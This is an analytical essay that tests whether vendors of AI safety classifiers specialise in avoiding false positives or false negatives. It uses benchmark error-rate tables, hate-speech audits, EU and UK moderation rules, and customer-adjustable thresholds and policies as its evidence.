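The best test would be contracts or tenders that state the error rates a buyer will accept, but companies have little reason to publish them, since attackers could see the rate of misses and journalists could see both rates. Surveys are a poor substitute. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of public opinion in Germany and the United States, found the strongest support for moderation aimed at accuracy, reliability and safety. Respondents could support all three without choosing between them, so even someone who would readily accept twenty false positives to prevent one miss would do so. The result therefore doesn't show how people trade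 one error against the other, which is what matters for the model.

A customer's size matters less if the vendor charges per request. A bank with ten million requests a month has more to lose from both errors than a hobbyist with a thousand, but it also pays more, so only the stakes per request affect which vendor it prefers. Those could still be higher for the bank on both errors, though the gap would be far smaller than the gap in total stakes. In Kumar's model, each customer pays one price whatever its volume, so the objection that large customers have more to lose from both errors applies more strongly to the model than it would to a real market with metered prices.

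### An experiment on which mistake people prefer

*Second-Best Fairness* (Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2023), which Kumar cites, tested how people trade off the two errors when they can't avoid both. It studies welfare payments, and its terms are the reverse of a classifier's. A false negative means refusing money to someone who deserves it, which resembles blocking a harmless request, and a false positive means paying someone who doesn't deserve it.

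*FAIR paper published in American Economic Review* (Folkestad, 2023) describes a study of 26,500 people from the general populations of the United States and Norway. In the main experiment, each participant decided whether to pay a worker who had claimed compensation meant only for workers who had not been offered work. The study randomly varied what participants were told about how likely the claim was to be false, according to the trade publication HRZone. Most people worried more about refusing an honest claim than about paying a false one. Most also felt strongly about one of the two mistakes, and few were close to indifferent. Americans were more opposed to paying undeserving claimants than Norwegians were, and right-wing voters were more opposed than other voters.

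An earlier experiment shows how strong these preferences can be. Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016), in *False positives and false negatives in distributive choices*, offered 2,000 online workers a choice between doing a 15-minute word puzzle and merely claiming to have done it, and 47.3% chose to lie. Another 2,000 people, half of them American and half Norwegian, then divided $16 among eight workers. They could give $4 each to four workers who had certainly done the puzzle, or $2 to all eight, although some of the other four might be cheats. Each participant saw one version, with a stated number of cheats:

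- With one cheat among the second four, 18.5% paid only the first group. They left three honest workers unpaid to keep money from one cheat.
- With three cheats, about two thirds paid everyone. They rewarded three cheats so that one honest worker would not go without.

(The slides give the larger share as 68.3%, but their three groups add up to 100% only if it was 63.8%, so two digits were probably swapped.) Sharing the money equally also appeals to people who simply like equality, so the experiment may overstate how many would tolerate cheats for the sake of an honest worker.

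If customers for classifiers resemble these participants, Kumar's model fits them only partly. They take sides, as it assumes, but they don't divide evenly. Those who most want to spare the innocent outnumber those who most want to stop the guilty by more than three to one. Such a market gives vendors more reason to reduce false positives than misses, as in the earlier calculation with a skewed population.

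The experiment can't settle whether people weigh the two errors in opposite ways, because it measures only how much a person minds one error relative to the other. Someone who cares intensely about both would make the same choice as someone who barely cares about either, if their ratios matched. The participants' situation was also very different from that of a company buying software. They had nothing to lose, the sums were a few dollars, and the worst outcome was a stranger getting an undeserved bonus. People who would let three cheats through to spare one honest worker might feel differently about letting through three requests for help with a weapon.

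### Legal duties on platforms

The law can change how a customer weighs the two errors by making one of them worse for the customer. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and other services that carry users' content, makes companies disclose both kinds of error. Article 15, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires yearly public reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Most small firms are exempt.

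The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires these reports to give each classifier's accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the detection rate). The largest platforms must also break the figures down by language. The regulation's templates became mandatory in July 2025, and Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026) reported that the first round of standardised reports was due at the end of February 2026. The templates set no minimum for any of the figures, so the reporting rule itself penalises neither error. A platform that dislikes bad publicity would still have some reason to reduce both.

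In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the accuracy figures published so far "essentially meaningless". Davy links recall to users' safety and precision to their freedom of expression, and shows how hard it is to judge either from simple counts. In late 2024, Meta took action against 66.6 million items of nudity and sexual content, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had evidently removed more harmless posts, but nobody outside the company could tell how many, because not everyone appeals.

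Davy expected the basic reports to omit precision and recall, but the Commission's templates have a row for each. Each company can choose how to calculate them, provided it describes its method. The Commission also asks for recall "for automatically removed content", which can't be calculated from the removed content alone because recall depends on what the classifier left up. Precision depends on how common harmful posts are, so a platform with few of them would report far lower precision than a platform with many, even if both used the same classifier.

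In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom puts more weight on misses. It issues codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, and its *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse. Services can find known images by comparing files against a list, which rarely goes wrong. Finding new images requires a classifier, so more false positives are likely. The recommendation still has to go through Parliament, and Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending such detection to more kinds of harm.

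Critics raised the problem of false positives while Ofcom was still consulting. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, an article in the technology-law press, warned that a tool tuned to catch more illegal content will usually flag more lawful content too. It added that an automated tool has little information beyond the post itself, although whether an offence took place often depends on what happened elsewhere.

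Ofcom also has a separate power over terrorism and child sexual abuse content, which may lead to an official limit on error rates. In its *Consultation* (2024), Ofcom asked for views on minimum standards of accuracy for the detection technology it would accredit. In May 2026, it advised the government on those standards and favoured accreditation based on audits, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). A minimum standard could limit both kinds of error, depending on how the government defines accuracy.

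The European and British rules would affect customers' weights differently. Ofcom's recommendations give platforms more reason to avoid misses and about the same reason as before to avoid false positives, which would turn the affected platforms into customers for a low-miss vendor. The European reports expose large platforms to criticism for both errors, so they increase both weights. They expose most small firms to criticism for neither. Neither set of rules applies to most of the market for safety classifiers, because both concern what people post and share online. A company that puts a classifier in front of an internal assistant, as Shell does, has to set its own weights.

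## Do vendors' measured error rates show specialisation?

Vendors' measured error rates mostly do not show specialisation. In the broadest independent test, nearly all classifiers flag very few plainly harmless requests, but they differ in how many harmful ones they miss. The pattern that Kumar's model predicts appears in tests on disguised requests and in a 2024 audit of hate-speech filters, but both results have simpler explanations than competition.

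### What the prediction looks like on a plot

Suppose we plot each vendor's false-positive (FP) rate on the horizontal axis and its false-negative (FN) rate on the vertical axis. In Kumar's model, the low-alarm vendor sits at the upper left and the low-miss vendor at the lower right, so a line through them slopes downward. As each vendor reduces the error it is already better at avoiding, the low-alarm vendor moves left and the low-miss vendor moves down, so the distance between them grows. If vendors differ mainly in quality, the pattern slopes upward instead, because a better classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds.

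A downward slope is only weak evidence for the model, because several copies of one classifier with different thresholds would also produce it. The vendors may have chosen those thresholds to avoid competing or for some other reason, or the person running the test may have chosen them.

### Plain requests and answers

Waibl and colleagues tested 24 of their 33 systems on 1,400 requests, 1,100 of them harmful. They also tested 23 systems on 1,300 pairs of requests and answers, 1,000 of them harmful. They wrote some of the harmful requests, took others from existing collections and generated the rest with an uncensored language model. Two authors checked every request and kept only clear cases.

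Nearly every system went through these tests five times, and the results barely changed between runs. The main uncertainty comes from the number of test items. A classifier that flags none of the 300 harmless requests could still have a true FP rate of up to 1.3%.

The table shows one purpose-built classifier from each of eight companies. If a company had more than one in the test, the table uses the one that detected the most.

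| Classifier | Requests: FP rate | Requests: FN rate | Answers: FP rate | Answers: FN rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode (Alibaba) | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 0.3% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Lakera Guard, default policy (Lakera) | 20.3% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (NVIDIA) | 0.1% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
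| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 2.0% | 29.6% | 2.7% | 17.7% |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 1.7% | 47.1% | not reported | not reported |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 0.0% | 81.7% | 0.0% | 82.0% |

Seven of the eight classifiers flagged at most 2% of harmless requests but missed between 5% and 82% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma's few false alarms don't show that it specialises in avoiding them, because Qwen3Guard raised no more and caught five times as many harmful requests. On these figures, no customer would choose ShieldGemma at the same price.

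Among the 15 purpose-built classifiers in the test, those with higher false-positive rates mostly missed more harmful requests too, which is the opposite of what Kumar's argument implies. Ten had false-positive rates below 1% and missed between 5% and 17% of harmful requests. Three had false-positive rates of around 2% and missed between 26% and 47%. Lakera Guard and ShieldGemma do not fit this pattern.

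In Kumar's formulas, a vendor that trails on one error rate and ties on the other keeps a third of the customers by charging half its rival's price. Under the model, such a vendor would pull ahead on the tied error, but a vendor with a false-positive rate near zero can barely reduce it further. On plain requests, vendors that lag behind can therefore compete on false negatives, on price or on something other than accuracy.

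Lakera, which sells security software for AI systems, is the only company in the table with a high false-positive rate. On answers, its classifier detected 93.9% of harmful items and flagged 14.0% of harmless ones. Six other systems, including Qwen3Guard, detected more of the harmful answers and flagged fewer of the harmless ones, although the difference in detection is within the margin of error. On requests, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian had clearly lower rates of both errors than Lakera. Lakera's customers therefore get many more false positives than they would with the best rivals, and no fewer misses.

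The nine general models used as judges also appear in the left column. None flagged more than 1.7% of harmless requests, and they missed between 6% and 38% of harmful ones. BELLS, this benchmark's 2025 predecessor, found that general models outperformed commercial classifiers when simply asked whether a request was harmful. Waibl and colleagues revise that finding. On plain requests and answers, the best purpose-built classifiers now match the best general models, with no statistically significant differences between the top performers of each kind.

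The harmless requests in this test were easy, which may be why nearly everyone did well on them. Vendors could still differ on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or by amounts too small to detect with 300 items. A true FP rate of 1.3% would matter a great deal in practice because it would produce 1,287 false alarms in 100,000 requests if 1% of them were harmful.

### Disguised requests

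Waibl and colleagues also tested 19 systems on about 19,000 requests whose wording disguises what the sender wants. Nearly 2,000 of these were harmless but disguised in the same ways. On this test, the purpose-built detectors form exactly the slope the model predicts. The table adds two general models for comparison.

| System | FP rate | FN rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 81.9% | 4.7% |
| PIGuard (academic) | 58.5% | 27.3% |
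| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | 50.4% | 36.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (Meta) | 31.0% | 47.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M (Meta) | 26.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge (OpenAI) | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge (OpenAI) | 12.5% | 13.6% |

Each detector in the list has fewer false positives and more misses than the one above it, but none of the five distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones well. The two error rates of a system that flagged items at random would always add up to 100 points. The detectors' rates add up to between 79 and 87, compared with about 26 for GPT-5.4. The detectors differ mainly in how readily they flag anything disguised, as copies of one weak classifier with different thresholds would.

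Specialising in this way does not make a product competitive. GPT-5.4 has lower rates of both errors than every detector except Lakera Guard, which has a lower miss rate only because it flags more than four fifths of harmless content. A customer would have to consider misses extremely bad to prefer Lakera Guard.

What counts as an error is also open to disagreement. Waibl and colleagues labelled disguised harmless requests as harmless because they were testing for harmful intent, but the developer of a detector for disguises could reasonably say that it is meant to flag them. Also, 836 of the harmless items are versions of a single sentence. Leaving them out lowers all five detectors' false-positive rates but doesn't change their order.

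The same systems did better at spotting prompt injection, which is text meant to replace a model's instructions. Lakera Guard detected 95.6% of these attempts and flagged 14.4% of harmless texts, while PIGuard detected 92.1% and flagged 0.3%. No general model detected more than 69.2%, but they were asked about harm rather than injection, and many of the planted instructions were not very harmful.

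### How many pairs of vendors are split?

The table counts the pairs of purpose-built products from different developers that show split dominance (each is better on one type of error) or strict dominance (one is better on both). A product counts as better on a type of error only if the two products' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The table includes only the larger of Meta's two Prompt Guard models.

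| Task | Pairs | Split | Strict | Better on one error, no clear difference on the other | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 28 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| Answers | 21 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Disguised requests | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 16 | 6 | 34 | 5 |

Sixteen pairs, about a quarter, are split, and 12 of them include Lakera. Only four of the 42 pairs without Lakera are split, three of them on disguised requests. By far the most common result is that one vendor misses less and the other has no clear advantage.

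This test can miss real differences, because two intervals can overlap even when one product is reliably better. On plain requests, for example, Qwen3Guard caught 29 harmful requests that Granite Guardian missed, while Granite Guardian caught only nine that Qwen3Guard missed. That difference is significant in a paired comparison but appears as unclear in the table. With a larger set of harmless requests, some pairs would probably move out of the fourth column, and some of those might turn out to be split.

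General models used as judges show a similar pattern on disguised requests. Among GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, four of the ten pairs are split, and all four include Mistral's model. It has the lowest FP rate, at 6.1%, and the highest miss rate, at 31.8%. The other four models have FP rates between 12% and 16%, too close to distinguish.

### Newer and larger general models

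The model also predicts that some vendors will reduce misses while others reduce false positives. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related general models on the disguised requests. The table gives the change in each error rate, in percentage points, from the older or smaller model to the newer or larger one.

| Comparison | Change in FP rate | Change in FN rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 against 4.5 (newer) | −11.0 | −2.0 |
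| GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2 (newer) | −3.4 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5 mini against GPT-5 nano (larger) | −10.5 | +7.0 |
| Ministral 14B against 3B (larger) | −19.6 | +6.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 against Ministral 14B (larger) | −3.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b against 20b (larger) | +3.6 | −18.5 |

In five of the six comparisons, the newer or larger model flags fewer harmless requests, and in three of those five it also misses more harmful ones. The sixth comparison is hard to interpret because the smaller gpt-oss model refused to give a verdict on many prompts. If those refusals count as flags, the larger model's miss rate is still 11 points lower, and the two models' false-positive rates are about the same.

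Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral therefore all moved toward fewer false positives on the plot. If vendors were specialising, at least one should have moved the other way. The shared movement looks more like the earlier examples in which customers mind false positives most, or ignore part of the harm from misses.

The two comparisons over time show the same tendency on prompt injection, where the gap in misses is larger. GPT-5.4's miss rate was about 13 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was about 16 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, while false positive rates fell by less than two points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a verdict on only 60% of these items, so its figures are less reliable.

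This is still weak evidence about competition between classifier vendors. Only two of the six comparisons follow a product through time, and the rest compare models of different sizes. The models were also built as assistants, not filters. Their developers may have trained them to refuse less because users complained, or the models may have become better at recognising a harmless request in an odd form. Either change would lower false positives even if no classifier vendor had responded to a rival.

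### Hate-speech filters in 2024

An older group of services comes closer to the prediction. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services that detect hate speech. They compared error rates on four existing human-labelled datasets in spring 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results. ToxiGen is largely machine-written text with implied hate. Civil Comments contains long reader comments, HateXplain contains short, explicit posts, and SBIC contains real posts with implied stereotypes. Each cell below gives the FP rate, then the FN rate.

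| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7% / 52% | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 39% / 36% | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6% / 33% | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 16% / 64% | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 1% / 75% | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |

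Comparing the services two at a time on each collection gives 40 pairs, of which 25 are split and 15 strict. (OpenAI's 33% on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. The accuracy reported for the same test implies about 54%, which would make two more pairs split.)

Google's service accounts for most of the split pairs. 15 of its 16 pairs are split, compared with only 10 of the 24 pairs that don't include it. Google had the highest false-positive rate on every collection and the lowest false-negative rate on three of them, so it appears to specialise in avoiding false negatives. No other service has a clear position across the collections. Perspective had the lowest false-positive rate on two collections and OpenAI on the other two, while Amazon had lower rates of both errors than Microsoft on three of the four.

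The widest gap in the table is between two services owned by Google. On ToxiGen, Perspective, which comes from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, flagged 1% of harmless texts and missed 75% of hateful ones, while Google's own service flagged 39% and missed 36%. Competition between companies cannot explain why one company's products are at opposite ends of the trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

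Thresholds may explain much of the difference in error rates. Hartmann and colleagues also measured how often each service scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one, which does not depend on any threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective did so 83% of the time and Amazon 79%, yet Perspective's accuracy was lower, at 62% against 70%. Perspective ranked the texts better, but the threshold used in the audit let most of the hateful ones through. A customer using a lower threshold would have missed fewer hateful texts but flagged more harmless ones.

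The audit also casts doubt on the assumption in Kumar's model that a vendor can reduce one error without changing the other. Hartmann and colleagues swapped words for minority groups with words for majority groups in otherwise identical sentences, measured how much individual words contributed to wrong decisions, and read about 2,000 of the errors. The services relied heavily on words that name a group. They flagged neutral statements about gay, Jewish or Muslim people and missed hateful statements that were indirect. In the worst case, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, when only 200 were.

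If one weakness causes both false positives and false negatives, fixing it reduces both. Kumar's formulas imply that a vendor has a financial incentive to do so. In the running example, the low-miss vendor loses revenue if it cuts only its false positives, but its revenue rises by 21% if it cuts both error rates by two percentage points.

### Harder harmless examples

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 classifiers on more than 100,000 examples from eight fields, including finance, law and education. (Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, a vendor whose products were not in the test.) They drew up rules from published policies, had language models write examples that break each rule, and had those examples rewritten to comply with the rule while staying on the same topic. The harmless examples are therefore much closer to the harmful ones than everyday requests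 are.

For each field, the main results give the detection rate and the F1 score, a single figure that combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are right. Since the test set has about equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the FP rate *f* follows from the detection rate *d*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{1+d+f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{2d}{F_1} - 1 - d$$

The table applies this to the finance examples, which cover fraud, insider trading and money laundering.

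| Classifier | FN rate | Implied FP rate |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 14% | 4% |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 23% | 1% |
| GPT-4o as judge (OpenAI) | 24% | under 1% |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 39% | under 1% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 47% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 39% | 47% |
| OmniMod (OpenAI) | 91% | about 1% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 100% | cannot be derived |

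In some of these pairs, each vendor does better on one type of error. IBM's classifier misses far less harmful text than NVIDIA's but flags slightly more harmless text. In other pairs, one vendor does better on both, as IBM does against Amazon and Meta. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 2% of the plainly harmless requests in BELLS-O but about 47% of the harmless finance examples, so a vendor's position depends heavily on the kind of harmless text tested.

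Microsoft's classifier, an older OpenAI moderation tool and the smaller ShieldGemma detected none of the harmful examples in finance. A classifier that detects nothing is no more useful than having no filter, however few harmless texts it flags. A low false-positive rate doesn't require so many misses, since GPT-4o kept false positives under 1% and still caught three quarters of the harmful examples.

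Kang and colleagues found a general tendency across the 19 classifiers to accept misses to avoid false alarms. On social media examples, average precision was 70% and the average detection rate was 48%. This fits the shared movement among general models better than specialisation. But a classifier also misses a lot when it doesn't recognise a kind of harm, and average precision and detection rates don't show whether the misses come from that or from a deliberate preference for fewer alarms.

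F1 scores alone can hide specialisation. In finance, Llama Guard 2 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail have almost the same F1 score (64.6 and 64.1), but Llama Guard 2 misses 17% of harmful examples and flags about 74% of harmless ones, while Bedrock Guardrail misses 47% and flags about 12%.

The same problem affects the main table in *TRACE*, which gives only F1 scores. The table covers 18 classifiers, tested on requests, on the reasoning that models write before answering, and on final answers. The 8B version of PolyGuard had the best score on requests, 91.2. With 57% of requests harmful, that score could mean an FN rate of 16% with no false positives, an FP rate of 26% with no misses, or anything in between.

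Fourteen of the 18 classifiers scored highest on requests, lower on answers and lowest on reasoning. WildGuard, for example, fell from 86.4 on requests to 59.6 on reasoning. The best score any classifier got on reasoning was 84.3. This shared weakness is some evidence against specialisation, because vendors that competed by being good at different things might have had different weak spots.

### Specialising in types of harm

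Vendors differ more clearly in which harms they detect than in which kind of error they avoid. In BELLS-O, Microsoft's classifier detected 90% of hate speech and 90% of self-harm requests, about as many as Qwen3Guard, but only 7% of hacking requests and 13% of privacy-invading requests. GPT-5.2 showed nearly the opposite pattern, detecting 99.8% of hacking requests but only 64% of hate speech and 67% of self-harm requests. These gaps are too wide to be chance, even though Microsoft's figures come from a single run of 100 requests per category.

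This is a different kind of horizontal differentiation from Kumar's. A forum worried about hate speech might choose Microsoft's classifier, while a company worried about hacking would not. As in the theory of products with several characteristics, rivals that already differ in the harms they cover have less reason to differ in their balance of errors. The total miss rate of 47% for Microsoft's classifier is therefore of little use to a customer who needs only some of those harms covered. The figure also partly reflects Waibl and colleagues' decision to give every category the same number of requests.

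The field as a whole also detects some harms less reliably than others. Averaged over all 24 systems, detection was lowest for cheating, plagiarism and spam, at 66%, and hate speech, at 73%. It was about 90% for weapons of mass destruction, physical harm and harm to children. At least on plainly worded requests, vendors miss most in the categories where a single miss usually does less damage. Scams and manipulation, at 74%, are a worrying exception.

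### Movement over time, and its causes

Two of these sources bear on whether purpose-built classifiers diverge. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run about six months earlier. On requests, 17 of the 22 systems with an earlier result had detection rates within two points of it, and most of the larger changes came from how the tests were scored.

Lakera Guard's error rates changed, most likely because of an update. Its detection rate on answers rose by 7.8 points, as expected of a vendor that prioritises few misses. But on requests it got slightly worse on both errors, as its false-positive rate rose from 16.0% to 20.3% and its detection rate fell by 1.2 points.

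Meta's Llama Guard gives a longer history. The rates below come from the finance examples, with FP rates derived as before.

| Version | FN rate | Implied FP rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 87% | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 17% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 39% | 47% |

Over four versions, Meta's classifier moved from one end of the trade-off between false positives and false negatives to the other, then back to the middle. None of the versions did much better on these examples than random flagging would. On Meta's own Instagram policies, however, the average F1 score rose from 29 to 61. Meta seems to have been extending its product to more kinds of harm, with large swings in error rates in areas it had not targeted, rather than choosing one type of error and steadily reducing it.

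A vendor's position also depends on choices that testers make. Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of harmful requests but would detect 82.3% in its looser mode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 74.5% of requests correctly with a one-line instruction and 84.5% with a longer one, but Waibl and colleagues used the short instruction for every general model. In their first run, a small Mistral model detected a suspiciously high 97% of harmful requests. Another Mistral model had written many of the test requests, and the score fell to 94% after the team had those requests reworded. They also point out that a rival comparison comes from Guardrails AI, a vendor whose own products rank first in most of the comparison's categories.

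Even a clear, stable slope would not show that competition caused it. A vendor might accept many false positives because its first customers were banks, because it trained its classifier on attacks and little ordinary text, or because it expects customers to change the default threshold. Many of the classifiers in these tests are also free downloads, whose developers do not depend on the revenue that motivates vendors in Kumar's model. A proper test would follow the same vendors for several years, at the thresholds their customers use, and check whether their error rates diverged after a rival entered the market.

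## Can customers set the balance of errors themselves?

Customers can often set the balance themselves, because many vendors let them choose a threshold, a mode or a written policy. In Kumar's model, by contrast, each product has one fixed pair of error rates. When the balance is adjustable, two customers who weigh false positives and false negatives differently can buy the same classifier and each choose their own setting, which weakens vendors' reason to specialise. However, customers may keep the default, and changing a setting can't make up for gaps in what the classifier learned.

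### Scores, levels and modes

OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category of harm, and customers can compare it with any threshold they like. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, object that customers have to build that step themselves. Their own open-source classifier accepts a threshold with every request. It is a language model whose first word of output is either "safe" or "unsafe". The model computes a number *z* for each of the two words, and the score is

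$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If the number for "unsafe" is 0.5 lower than the number for "safe", the score is 0.38, which is enough to block the request at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Wang and Li suggest 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as three standard settings. Customers can also switch categories off, as a creative-writing site might do with political content.

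Other vendors' products let customers choose among a few levels instead of a continuous scale. These include Microsoft's filter, which uses severity levels, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, and Google's Model Armor. Lakera's documentation lists four levels, from L1, with very few false positives, to L4, with very few misses.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some products would allow and others would not. Controversial content counts as harmful in strict mode and harmless in loose mode. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained several models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, which made some models stricter than others. They then applied the label to items on which a strict model and a lenient one disagreed.

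Waibl and colleagues give miss rates for both modes on plainly worded content:

| Model and task | Strict: FP rate | Strict: FN rate | Loose: FN rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model (8B), requests | 0.0% | 5.1% | 17.7% |
| Larger model (8B), answers | 0.0% | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| Smallest model (0.6B), requests | 0.7% | 7.3% | 19.4% |
| Smallest model (0.6B), answers | 0.7% | 7.2% | 12.8% |

The larger model had no false positives on this test, so loose mode, which can only remove flags, would give a customer no benefit and would miss more than three times as many harmful requests.

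Loose mode does better on datasets whose labellers tolerated borderline requests. The Qwen Team compared the F1 scores of both modes with those of a version of the 4B model that had only the two usual labels.

| Test collection | Two labels only | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

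The two-label model is a compromise that is not the best fit for any of the three collections. Offering both modes improves the result by five to ten points if the customer picks the right one, but picking the wrong one is worse than having no choice. The Qwen Team suggests that some collections allow doubtful requests, relying on the language model to answer them safely, while others rely on the filter to stop them at the start. By the same reasoning, a customer who also checks answers can use a looser setting for requests.

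### Policies that customers write

A threshold sets how much evidence of harm a classifier needs, while a written policy changes what counts as harm. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier that reads such a policy with each item, so one model can serve both a security research tool and a mental-health platform. The customer supplies an instruction that describes the product and how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content itself. Shieldstral returns a score, calculated as above from the words "yes" and "no".

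*Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) describes an example service with two entry points, one for public customer support and one for security researchers. Each has its own policy and its own threshold, which the developer has to calibrate. A request to plan a simulated password attack for a training lab might be acceptable at the researchers' entry point but suspicious at the customer support one. A company could therefore use one classifier for both a security team that wants few false positives and a public chatbot that needs few false negatives.

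*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well classifiers follow unfamiliar policies. Each test question named one narrow kind of harm, and some of the harmful texts belonged to a neighbouring kind, such as kidnapping when the question was about physical violence, so a classifier that flagged everything unpleasant would do badly. The Shieldstral classifier had an F1 score of 91.3, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which also reads a written policy, had 94.1. OpenAI's model is nearly seven times as large and writes out its reasoning before it answers, which makes it slower. Mistral designed the test for its own product, but the test used different categories and language models from those used for the training data.

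Rewording an instruction can also change the error rates in ways the customer did not intend. Waibl and colleagues tried three instructions on general models used as judges. Their accuracy figures imply that GPT-5.2 missed about 8% of harmful requests with a short instruction to classify them. It missed 18% with a longer instruction that described it as a content moderation system, and 13% when that instruction also listed the categories of harm. False positives stayed at or below 0.3% throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with either of the longer instructions than with the short one. A customer can predict which way changing a threshold will shift the errors, but has to test a new wording to learn its effect.

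Some vendors train a separate classifier on each customer's policy. *From Policy Document to Inline Classifier in 24 Hours* (Kohan, 2026) describes Vector, a product from the safety company Alice. A large language model reads the policy and labels examples, and a small model learns to reproduce those labels. Alice says the classifier is ready within 24 hours and scores nearly all messages in under 120 milliseconds. One financial firm used it to detect personal investment advice that its assistant must never give. Kohan's article is marketing and gives no error rates.

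Customers who run a classifier on their own machines can adapt it themselves. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small correction layer to a classifier. The layer uses the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely a verdict is to conflict with the customer's policy, and reverses the verdict if a conflict is more likely than not. It has separate estimators for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because wrong "safe" verdicts are missed harms and wrong "unsafe" verdicts are false alarms.

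Across three classifiers and two collections, the layer raised agreement with the policy in all six combinations, in the best case from 78.7% to 92.0%. It caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifier had passed. The false-positive rate fell in three combinations and rose by up to seven percentage points in the other three, so the improvement didn't come only from flagging more. A language model had labelled the examples according to the policy, but the corrections also largely held up against human labels. The method doesn't work with a service that returns only a verdict or a score.

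### Selling a whole error curve

A customer who can move the threshold can trade an improvement in one error rate for an improvement in the other. Suppose a new version of a classifier misses fewer harmful requests at the same false-positive rate. A customer who cares more about false positives can raise the threshold until the miss rate returns to its previous level, which reduces false positives.

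The earlier bell-curve example shows how much each customer gains from a better classifier. The average scores of harmless and harmful requests are two standard deviations apart in the weaker classifier and 2.5 apart in the better one. Each customer picks the threshold that minimises its own cost of errors.

| FP weight (α) | Cost with weaker classifier | Cost with better classifier | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
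| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.112 | 0.077 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.106 | 0.053 |

Every customer prefers the better classifier at equal prices, so the differentiation is vertical. The better classifier's vendor does not need to decide which error to reduce, because customers decide that themselves. If both classifiers had the same trade-off curve between false positives and false negatives and every customer set their own threshold, the products would be identical and competition would push their prices to zero, whatever thresholds the vendors had chosen.

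Even when customers can set the thresholds themselves, vendors can still specialise, because their classifiers can have differently shaped trade-off curves. For example, one classifier might recognise 70% of harmful requests with certainty but be unable to tell the rest from harmless ones, while another recognises 70% of harmless requests with certainty but can't tell the rest from harmful ones. The first can avoid all false positives by missing 30% of harmful requests, and the second can avoid all misses by flagging 30% of harmless requests. The two curves cross, so at equal prices customers with α above one half will buy the first classifier and the others will buy the second.

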